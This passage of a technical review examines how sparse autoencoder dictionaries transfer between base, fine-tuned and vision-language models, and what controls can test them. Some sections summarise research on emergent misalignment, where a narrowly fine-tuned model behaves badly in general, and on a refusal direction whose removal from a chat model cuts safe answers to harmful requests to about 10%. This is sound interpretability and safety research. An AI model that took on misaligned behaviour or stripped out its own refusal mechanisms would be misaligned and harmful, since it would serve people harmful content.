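Including these tokens multiplied the base SAE's average squared error by more than 500 and roughly halved its explained variance. The native SAE's figures hardly changed, because it was trained on these activations. When the reconstructions replace the real activations, errors on these tokens also spread to later tokens through attention.

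Further training can change which tokens are extreme. In the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, every extreme token was the start-of-text token, but in the chat version 71% were other tokens, all within the first ten positions. Image tokens occupy those positions in Venhoff and colleagues' setup, so a mismatch between model versions could affect the first few image tokens far more than an average over ordinary text suggests.

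The repair takes little training. Kissane and colleagues trained the base Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens from the instruct model, compared with 800 million for an SAE trained from scratch. Explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the native SAE's 69.4%, with fewer active features. For Qwen, 2.5 million tokens raised explained variance from −160% to 74.2%. They did not check whether the features stayed as interpretable after this tuning, which matters more than explained variance for a probe that relies on text descriptions.

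### When the old dictionary fails

On the first-generation Gemma 2B, the base SAE failed on the chat model even with the extreme tokens excluded. It recovered 25% of the loss, and its explained variance was −1,499%, so its error was 16 times the variance of the activations. The chat SAE, applied to the base model, activated an average of 6,928 of its 32,768 features per token. Kissane and colleagues attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights.

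*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project, extends the test to two models fine-tuned for narrow tasks. One is a Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems, and the other is an instruction-tuned Gemma 2B trained further on Python code. The project first compared the activations of the models in each pair on the same tokens, then applied the base SAE to both models.

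| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations, base and tuned | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Variance explained, tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Rise in loss from the SAE, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Rise in loss from the SAE, tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations, base and tuned | 0.96 | 0.39 |

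The similarity of activations predicted which SAE would transfer, and computing it takes only a forward pass through each model. But results from two models aren't enough to determine at what similarity between 0.67 and 0.96 an SAE stops working, and there may be no sharp threshold.

The last row of the table shows how consistently individual features behave. For each feature, the project correlated its activations in the base model with its activations on the same tokens in the tuned model. In Gemma, about 10% of the features still had a correlation above 0.8, although the reconstruction as a whole had collapsed. The project leaves open whether this is noise. If it is real, it may explain an odd result in the work on images. This SAE comes from the same set that Chen and colleagues applied to LLaVA-Gemma. Some features matched dolphins and skyscrapers well there, even though such SAEs don't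 transfer even to the chat version of this Gemma. A minority of features could survive and produce those matches, in which case little could be inferred from them about the rest of the dictionary.

### Gemma Scope on instruction-tuned models

Lieberum and colleagues tested transfer for Gemma 2, the family that most of the image studies use. They had the instruction-tuned 9B model write 1,024 replies to prompts from a fine-tuning dataset, then compared the base SAEs with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the others did, but their FVU was noticeably worse. The two measures disagreed in the same way for Mistral.

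They suggest that fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly the model uses its old features, and add a few new ones for conversation that matter little for predicting the next token. An old SAE would miss the new features, which would raise FVU without raising the loss much. This explanation fits the data, though they offer it as speculation. The native SAEs in this comparison were also not ideal, since their training text was ordinary documents wrapped in conversation markers.

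Researchers still use SAEs trained on a base model to study its instruction-tuned version. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used Gemma Scope on all 42 layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model for only three of those layers, so at least 39 of the SAEs they used must have come from the base model. They looked for features that predict harmful answers and features that identify the prompt's language, across eight languages. The two kinds of feature had similar directions in the late layers of Llama and Qwen but stayed largely separate in all layers of Gemma.

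They interpret this as a difference between the models, but the dictionaries differ as well. They trained their own SAEs for Llama and Qwen. Gemma Scope was trained on mostly English text, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is why their SAEs did worse on Europarl, a multilingual collection, than on the other kinds of text they tested. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also take their activations only from the last token of the prompt in its chat format. Transfer tests that average over thousands of tokens are weak evidence of how well an SAE fits at that position. In their interventions, they change some features and then replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, so any misfit between the base SAE and the tuned model also affects the output, including the loss of fluency they measure.

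### One dictionary for several checkpoints

If an SAE trained on the original model still works after the model is trained further, researchers can use it to find out what the further training changed. They run the same text through the model before and after that training, apply the SAE to both sets of activations, and compare the feature values. Each feature has the same direction in both cases, so any difference must come from the model's activations.

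In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained their own TopK SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The SAEs covered three depths in each model and had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time. To separate the effect of the text from that of the model, they changed the text first and then the model. Switching from web documents to real chat conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching to the chat model on those conversations added 2–3%. This agrees with the Mistral results, where the text also mattered more than the weights. Reconstruction barely worsened for Qwen2.5, which they attribute to its base models having already seen many conversations.

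Their main question was why the SAEs transfer at all. Kissane and colleagues had pointed to the similarity of the activations. Galichin and colleagues therefore selected the tokens on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, between 13% and 17% of the total depending on depth. On these tokens, they computed two ratios:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

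ER compares the SAE's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two activations, and IR is the overlap between the sets of active features, $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$. ER ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and IR from 0.1 to 0.5. The paper concludes that fine-tuning mostly makes old features active in new places, and calls this feature drift.

The ER result is weaker than it looks, because the low ratios mostly reflect the SAE's reasonable accuracy. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity below 0.9 have a squared distance of at least 0.2, so an SAE with an error of 14% of the squared length would score 0.7 or less on every selected token. A low IR needs to be compared with the IR after a random change of the same size, which would also push some features out of the top 100.

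Their case study of refusal is more convincing. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a single direction controls whether the model refuses harmful requests. Galichin and colleagues approximated that direction by combining the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful prompts in the chat model. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original direction, but removing it from the chat model cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the original did. A second approximation, built from the 64 features that responded most in the base model, had a similarity of 0.34, and removing it left about 70% of the answers safe. The two sets had only 5 features in common.

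The old dictionary contains directions that matter for a behaviour the base model lacks. Fine-tuning may also have added something new, because a similarity of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. The prompts also had different formats in the two models, since a base model has no chat format, and this may account for some of the difference between the two sets of features.

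### Persona features

OpenAI used the same approach to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using a subset of its pretraining data. They then applied it to the post-trained GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They say they deliberately used an SAE from an earlier stage of training than either model, because they hypothesised that the representations that matter for generalisation form during pretraining.

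The search went as follows:

1. Run 44 test prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model, and average each feature's activation over them.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and see whether it starts giving misaligned answers. Adjust the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent.
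4. Keep the 10 features with the strongest effect, and check that subtracting them makes the fine-tuned models behave better.

A "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues found it active in every misaligned model they examined. The average increase in its activation could distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before a model's answers revealed a problem.

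A fixed dictionary suits this task better than it suits image tokens. If post-training has made the SAE somewhat inaccurate, the error affects both models and partly cancels in the difference. Steps 3 and 4 also don't depend on the encoder, because they add or subtract the direction itself. If this reliably switches the behaviour on and off, the direction is related to the behaviour, even if the encoder was inaccurate on the fine-tuned model.

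The method can't find a change that the old dictionary has no features for, since that change would end up in the reconstruction error rather than in the ranking. It can also pick up features whose activation rises for uninteresting reasons, such as the model talking more about medicine after training on medical advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses the second problem by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject, so that shifts caused only by the subject cancel out. Studies of images could likewise compare a model tuned on images and captions with one tuned on the captions alone.

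### Retraining the dictionary

The alternative is to let the dictionary follow the model. In stage-wise model diffing, researchers start from the old SAE, train it further on the new model's activations, and keep the numbering. They then compare each feature's direction before and after:

$$c_i = \cos\big(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{old}},\ \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{new}}\big)$$

A value near 1 means the feature kept its direction, and a low value means the direction rotated. Naghashyar and colleagues used this method when they trained the Llama Scope SAEs further on LLaVA-MORE. Their four versions differed in their starting point and in which tokens counted towards the loss.

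| Tokens in the loss | Starting point | Mean FVU | Range over layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 0.005 | 0.000–0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Image | Llama Scope | 0.037 | 0.017–0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Both | Llama Scope | 0.032 | 0.013–0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Both | random | 0.050 | 0.020–0.198 | 31.6 million |

The text version had the best fit, with about a ninth of the data that the image version had. But the absolute values are suspiciously good, since an FVU of 0.005 with 50 active features is far below the 0.31 that Kissane and colleagues' native SAE reached on Mistral with 101. The short, formulaic questions in this dataset help, but extreme-norm tokens may explain more of the difference because they can dominate a pooled FVU. Comparing rows is safer than relying on any single number, though extreme-norm tokens may also affect the image and text results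 differently.

Naghashyar and colleagues used the text version for the rest of their analysis because the image version's directions had rotated so far in the early layers. They wanted to know how the language model had changed, and they argue that text tokens are best for this because they receive image information through attention but stay close to the original representation. This choice is sensible, but it limits the later results to text tokens that follow an image.

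*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a method called MMDiff and added two models, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Both studies call a feature "adapted" if it is active enough when the model answers questions about images and its $c_i$ is in the lowest quarter. By this definition, about 5% of features are adapted in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5.

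These shares depend mainly on how many features pass the activity test, not on how much the dictionaries changed. The cut-off always selects the quarter of features with the lowest cosines, however little they rotated, so the share can never exceed 25%. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, or a rotation of 28 degrees, but two training runs that differed only in their random seed and data order already had an average cosine of 0.93. Batra and colleagues also looked for each feature's closest match anywhere in the old dictionary, which is a better measure of the change. They classed 96.4% of PaliGemma 2's features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new. At least four fifths of the "adapted" features must therefore count as preserved.

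Even this may understate the change, because the SAEs received little further training. The text version for LLaVA-MORE was trained on about 3 million tokens, far fewer than Llama Scope's original training used. The rotation also reflects changes in both the model and the data. The original SAEs were trained on the base language model with web text, and the new ones on the vision-language model with questions about images. Isolating the effect of the image training would also require training the old SAEs further on the base model with the same questions.

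### Removing the adapted features

Both studies then tested whether the model uses the features they found. They looked for adapted features that were active more often on questions about spatial relations than on general questions, and that stayed active when a neutral request replaced the question. To remove a feature, they subtracted its direction $\mathbf{v}$ (scaled to length 1) from the activations $\mathbf{y}$ at the text tokens, leaving the image tokens alone:

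$$\mathbf{y} \leftarrow \mathbf{y} - (\mathbf{y}^\top \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The test was Visual Spatial Reasoning, in which the model judges whether a sentence about the position of objects is true of a picture. In LLaVA-MORE, removing one feature for "above" lowered accuracy by 15.5 points on the examples that activate it, and by 0.1 points on general questions. The average drop for the ten features that Batra and colleagues list was 10.1 points, compared with 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. Accuracy on general questions never changed by more than 1.5 points.

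Two papers report identical numbers for all ten features in LLaVA-MORE, including the control column, but describe different experiments. Naghashyar and colleagues say they removed the direction at one layer and, as a control, removed random features from the same layer. Batra and colleagues say they removed it at every layer and, as a control, tested the same feature on sentences without spatial relations. The two descriptions can't both be right, so it's unclear what the controls for this model rule out.

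In a separate control for the PaliGemma 2 results, removing ten random features from the same layers lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. This comparison somewhat favours the chosen features, because they are ranked by the size of the drop and each is tested on the examples that activate it most. The strongest evidence comes from a wider safety test, in which Batra and colleagues removed 1,061 candidate features one at a time and measured how often the model went along with harmful requests that depend on an image. The rate fell by 9.7 points on average, with almost no effect on general questions. For a minority of features, however, removal made the model produce broken text, and the researchers had to filter these features out afterwards.

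The spatial features may have little to do with vision. Batra and colleagues kept the text fixed and replaced the picture with a different picture, a grey rectangle, or random noise. The spatial features lost only 7%, 8% and 13% of their activation respectively, while features for reading text in images lost 17%, 37% and 29%. Most of the spatial features' activation evidently comes from the words. Each sentence in VSR includes the word for the relation being tested, so removing a direction for "above" from the text tokens might hurt performance because the model can no longer process that word. Removing a text feature that the model had before the further training would give the same result.

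One experiment bears on whether image training created these features. Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from an earlier checkpoint of PaliGemma 2, which already accepted images but had not been instruction-tuned. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the final model, and two features that hurt the earlier model helped the final one. They conclude that the tuning introduced some of the spatial behaviour. But the directions came from an SAE trained on the final model, so they may fit the earlier one less well. The earlier model may also have been less accurate to begin with, which would leave less room for a drop.

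### What a moving dictionary loses

With a fixed SAE, a low error on image tokens is evidence that they resemble text. Once the SAE has trained on image tokens, a low error shows only that some set of directions can represent them sparsely, which is why even the SAE with a random start could fit them fairly well. The evidence of resemblance then has to come from how far the SAE's directions rotate during training, which depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the model.

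Retraining also makes the old descriptions uncertain, because they were based on text that activated the original features. A retrained feature may still have a cosine of 0.95 with its original direction, or it may now represent something else. Even if the direction hardly moved, the encoder may respond to different tokens. In both studies, GPT-4o-mini therefore wrote new descriptions of the selected features from the images and questions that activated each one most. These descriptions suit the new model better, but they can't show that images activate features whose meanings were already established from text, because images helped define those meanings.

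Starting from the old dictionary preserves some of the connection. Batra and colleagues found no feature in PaliGemma 2 whose best match had moved to a different number. They also trained an SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch and picked its ten best spatial features by how much more often they were active on spatial questions. All ten came from one early layer and were active on every example, and removing them had no effect. But without an old dictionary to compare with, they couldn't filter for adapted features, so the result tests the selection method as much as the dictionary.

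If a vision-language model's language model has been retrained, a sensible first step is to run the fixed SAE on the same text in the old and new language models. If FVU, feature counts and activations barely differ, the old dictionary is probably still good enough to use on image tokens. If they differ a lot, one could keep the dictionary's directions and retrain only the encoder and thresholds, though neither study tried this. The unchanged directions would serve as a common reference, and any remaining error would be easier to attribute to directions missing from the old dictionary. The feature descriptions would still need checking, since a new encoder can make an old feature activate in new contexts.

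## Control experiments with unnatural inputs, random networks and repeated training

A fixed SAE returns a set of active features for almost any vector, even a meaningless one. A result on image tokens is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the SAE responds to meaningless vectors and how much the result depends on the particular dictionary. Researchers have tested both, though nearly always on text.

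### A vector of zeros

The simplest meaningless input is a vector of zeros. Mayne and colleagues found that it produced the same two strongest features as their corrigibility steering vector, which they made from 340 pairs of contrasting prompts. The table lists the steering vector's five strongest features.

| Feature | Steering vector | Zeros | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 | 5.98 |
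| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 | 0.40 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | at most 10.74 | at least 11.90 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 | −0.91 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 | 0.61 |

Feature 12695 wasn't among the five strongest for the zeros, so the table gives only an upper limit for it. It is the only feature here that the steering vector changed much. A reader could learn nothing about corrigibility from the descriptions of the top two features.

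The cause is the encoder's offset, or bias. The score for feature 4888 is $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i$, where the offset $b_i$ is 86.20. A vector of zeros should score exactly 86.20, and the difference from 89.06 is too small to matter here. On random text, the components that all text activations share, which Mayne and colleagues call default components, make $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ strongly negative, and the offset brings the total back to about zero. The steering vector lacks these components. Its $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ was only about 6, and the rest of its score came from the offset.

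Rescaling the steering vector fails because only a large negative contribution could cancel the offset, and lengthening the vector makes its positive contribution larger. Making it ten times as long, for example, would raise its contribution from 6 to 60 and the score to about 149.

The other artefact comes from negative strengths. The steering vector described earlier pointed away from feature 14004, and the SAE instead activated feature 3517, whose direction is nearly opposite (cosine −0.82). Such errors could affect many features, because 51.2% of those active on either set of prompts were stronger on the negative set, and the SAE can't represent their contribution to the difference. One would expect a share of about half from any subtraction, since swapping the two sets would turn 51.2% into roughly 48.8%.

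Mayne and colleagues suggest passing the two activations through the SAE separately and subtracting the resulting codes. The SAE then receives only ordinary activations, and the differences can be negative. However, each difference includes the errors of two reconstructions.

### Which of these errors could affect image tokens

Negative strengths are mainly a problem for difference vectors. If text activations are non-negative sums of features, subtracting one from another will produce negative strengths, but an image token is not produced by such a subtraction. An adapter can output a vector that points away from some text feature, but there is no reason to expect this for half of the features. The problem fully applies to differences between image activations, such as the average activation on pictures of dogs minus the average on pictures of cats, when they are given to an SAE.

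A more realistic worry is that an adapter's output may lack the default components, and features like 4888 could then be active on every image token in the early layers. Even a long vector can lack these components. The attention and MLP parts of each layer probably add some default components, in which case the false activations would fade with depth. That would make early layers look worse than late ones, as they do in Venhoff and colleagues' curves.

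False activations would affect the three standard measurements differently. They raise the feature count directly. They may not raise the reconstruction error much, since a feature that points opposite to the default components can subtract what the decoder's offset wrongly added. The matching rate would hardly change, because Venhoff and colleagues drop every feature active on more than 5% of the images.

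### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the text natural and removes the learning from the language model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained new SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- the model at the start of training
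- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including or excluding the embedding table
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding every time the token occurs

For each SAE, Llama-3.1-70B described 100 features, then judged from each description whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the version with random embeddings scored near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained one. Reconstruction quality was broadly similar for the trained and randomised versions.

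A random network can produce features with good descriptions because each word still enters as the same vector every time. Random layers turn that vector into another fairly consistent one, which an SAE can find. At layer 4 of the untrained 6.9B model, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, academic papers or the papers for a vehicle. A description of this feature is easy to write and predicts its activations well. By contrast, a layer 8 feature in the trained model was active on text about economic development.

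To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over the vocabulary. If $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of feature $i$'s total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\,\log \pi_i(v)$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on 16 different tokens has an entropy of 2.8. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, so the randomised models' features didn't become more abstract with depth. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and good descriptions, which was rare in the randomised models.

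Heap and colleagues stress that their result is about the scores and doesn't imply that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Tests with a known right answer can show a difference between trained and random networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes SAEs for a transformer trained on transcripts of chess games. Researchers used the SAEs' features to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 when the same architecture had random weights. Heap and colleagues respond that chess may be a special case, because useful chess concepts, unlike many concepts in language, needn't be rare in the input.

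The random-network result is less of a problem for image tokens than for text. A random network produces a consistent vector for the word "dog", but nothing makes it produce the same vector for a photograph of a dog. A match between a text description and a picture is therefore less likely to occur by chance than a good score on text, as long as the judge doesn't accept descriptions too easily.

### Dictionaries of random directions

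Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They tested two baselines in addition to the frozen-decoder SAEs described earlier, which have fixed random directions. In the frozen-encoder baseline, the encoder's weights keep their random starting values, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen baseline, training can move the dictionary's directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

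The table gives averages over three training runs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features. The SAEs are BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that predicts a concept, such as a text's language, from the best one or five features. In causal editing, the researchers transfer feature values from a token such as "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model changes its answer about the city's country without changing its answers about other facts.

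| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline score in each pair comes from the best baseline for that test, and no single baseline does well on all three. The frozen decoder comes close to the fully trained SAEs on single-feature probing but is far behind them on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder does well on causal editing but is 13 points behind on five-feature probing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully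 trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The baselines are also not fully random. The frozen decoder in the table uses directions sampled to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly sampled directions, it explained only 43% of the variance.

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, and the argument about it seems wrong to me in one respect. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of one of the 73,728 starting directions is below $10^{-300}$. They conclude that these SAEs must work by combining nearly random directions. But a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still move a long way towards a feature. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the starting point and $\mathbf{g}$ a feature at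 right angles to it, then

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{g}$$

satisfies the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. The encoder's weights have no such limit and can align with the feature completely.

Their own tests with tighter limits fit this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, each direction can turn by at most 18 degrees, yet the SAE explained 69% of the variance, compared with 43% when the same kind of random directions were frozen. Small learned changes to the directions evidently improve reconstruction a lot. The tests also support Korznikov and colleagues' main point. The causal editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 under the tighter limit, so a high score doesn't require directions that closely match the model's features.

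Other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites an experiment in which researchers edited only a few features to try to control the GPT-2 small circuit that identifies who receives an object in a sentence. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. The survey also notes that causal-editing scores at the other two layers were near 0.5 for both trained and random SAEs, so only layer 12 is informative for that test. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE features to check predictions about clinical trials, found that trained features fitted their names better than random directions did.

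Studies of image tokens could use these baselines to test whether the directions SAEs learn from text are also useful for describing images. They probably are if trained SAEs explain much more of the variance in image tokens than frozen-decoder SAEs, as they do on text. If the two explain about the same amount, a low error on image tokens shows only that the tokens vary along a limited number of dimensions.

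### Training the dictionary again

An SAE starts from random weights, which a number called the seed determines. If SAEs recovered the one true set of features, changing the seed would make no difference beyond the numbering. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They compared the dictionaries as follows:

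1. Find the one-to-one pairing of features that gives the highest total cosine similarity between decoder directions.
2. Do the same for the encoder's weights.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

SAEs from repeated training runs shared only 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% on Pythia-160M, with 32,768. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1.

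Agreement between SAEs falls as their dictionaries grow. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of features between SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for an SAE with 15 features. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. This share averaged about 75%. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were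 stable and 10% were unstable. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. Longer training helped up to a point, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, 3–5% of features were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of descriptions of stable ones.

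The same procedure found hardly any stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights, although the descriptions of those features could still score highly. Stability is therefore a better check than description scores of whether features reflect something the model learned in training.

Groups of features seem to transfer better than single ones. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one SAE and found that they explained the unstable features of other SAEs about as well as those of the first. To show how this could happen, they simulated activations from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in the same two-dimensional plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but each described the plane with different directions, so features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the unstable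 features effectively span about 60% of the dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal anyway.

Some disagreement between dictionaries may also come from cutoffs, since two SAEs can contain similar directions but have different active features. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia models. Setting one active feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, because many scores lie just below the cutoff. Li also mapped how one layer's features affect the next, and transferred these maps between SAEs trained with different seeds. Much of each map was lost when the second SAE kept only its own active features, and the lost part lay on features just below its cutoff.

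The curves of error and feature count for image tokens should change fairly little with a different training seed, since they don't depend on which features are active. Claims about a single feature are more sensitive to the seed. The matching rate is somewhere in between, because it uses the strongest activations, which favours stable features, but its filter removes common features, which are more often stable.

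Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection, so it can't be used to measure how much the seed matters for SAEs trained on Gemma. The shared initialization may also explain part of the agreement between its dictionaries for different layers.

### How well descriptions predict activations

The usual test of a feature description is whether a language model can use it to predict the feature's activations on text that wasn't used to write the description. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 50 passages that activated a feature, at varying strengths, and 50 random passages that did not, so guessing would be right half the time. With descriptions written from the 15 strongest passages, the model was correct about 90% of the time for trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and examples from the whole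 range of activation strengths, got an average of 72%. A quarter of their descriptions scored below 62%, not much better than guessing.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested how repeatable such scores are. A Gemma Scope SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over five repetitions. A single comparison between two SAEs is reliable only if their scores differ by at least about 0.016. The average is therefore precise enough for most purposes, but it is little evidence of whether one particular description is right. Chanin also points out that researchers can't check this score against SAEs with known features, because artificial features have no meaning that can be put into words.

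The earlier estimates of chance matches assumed that an irrelevant description seems to fit an image 10% or 20% of the time. If a judge makes both kinds of error equally often and finds photographs as easy to judge as text, an accuracy of 72% implies a rate of 28%. At that rate, at least one of three irrelevant descriptions would seem to fit 63% of the time.

There is little evidence beyond text. Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues started from features that were active on an image and measured how often the features' descriptions fit it. They didn't test whether the same features stay inactive on images that their descriptions don't fit. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on images, but they used SAEs for the vision model CLIP and judged the features by eye. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, while many at layers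 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

A better test would copy the one used for text. A judge would get a feature's text description and a set of images, half of which activate the feature, and would try to pick out that half. This would catch the wrong description of a feature that Chen and colleagues found, which was active on photographs of clouds but described as being about cloud computing. The judge would do badly with that description and well with one written from the images, which would show that the feature was consistent but its label was wrong.

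### Controls for a layer-by-layer study

Most of the controls below need only stored activations or another run of the frozen model. The last two need extra SAEs.

| Control | Procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Give each layer's SAE a vector of zeros | How many of the features active on image tokens come from the offsets alone? |
| Random vectors at each layer | Draw vectors with the same mean and covariance as text activations | Does the SAE reconstruct image tokens any better than noise? |
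| Random vectors at the input | Put noise of the same length in place of the image tokens and run the model | Do the layers make any input look like text? |
| Shuffled patches | Mix tokens from many pictures into one sequence | Does the result depend on a coherent picture? |
| Mismatched images | Show the judge each image with another image's descriptions, at every layer | How high is the matching rate by chance? |
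| Random dictionary | Train SAEs with frozen random directions on text and apply them to images | Do directions learned from text matter for images? |
| Second dictionary | Repeat the study with SAEs trained from another seed | Which results depend on the particular SAE? |

The most informative addition to the Gemma studies would be feeding in random vectors. Like the soft prompts suggested earlier, this would show whether late convergence happens to any unfamiliar vector. The closest existing test is Heap and colleagues' version with random embeddings, where reconstruction error tended to rise with depth, while it fell for the other versions. This is mild evidence that a trained model doesn't just turn noise into something an SAE can describe. But they trained new SAEs on those activations, and every token in the sequence was noise, whereas an image normally comes with ordinary text.

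Mismatched images are the next priority because they require only more calls to the judge and the matching rate is hard to interpret without them. The shuffled-patch test is useful mainly alongside them. If shuffled patches gave the same error and feature count as real pictures, the SAE measurements would reflect separate patches rather than the whole scene.

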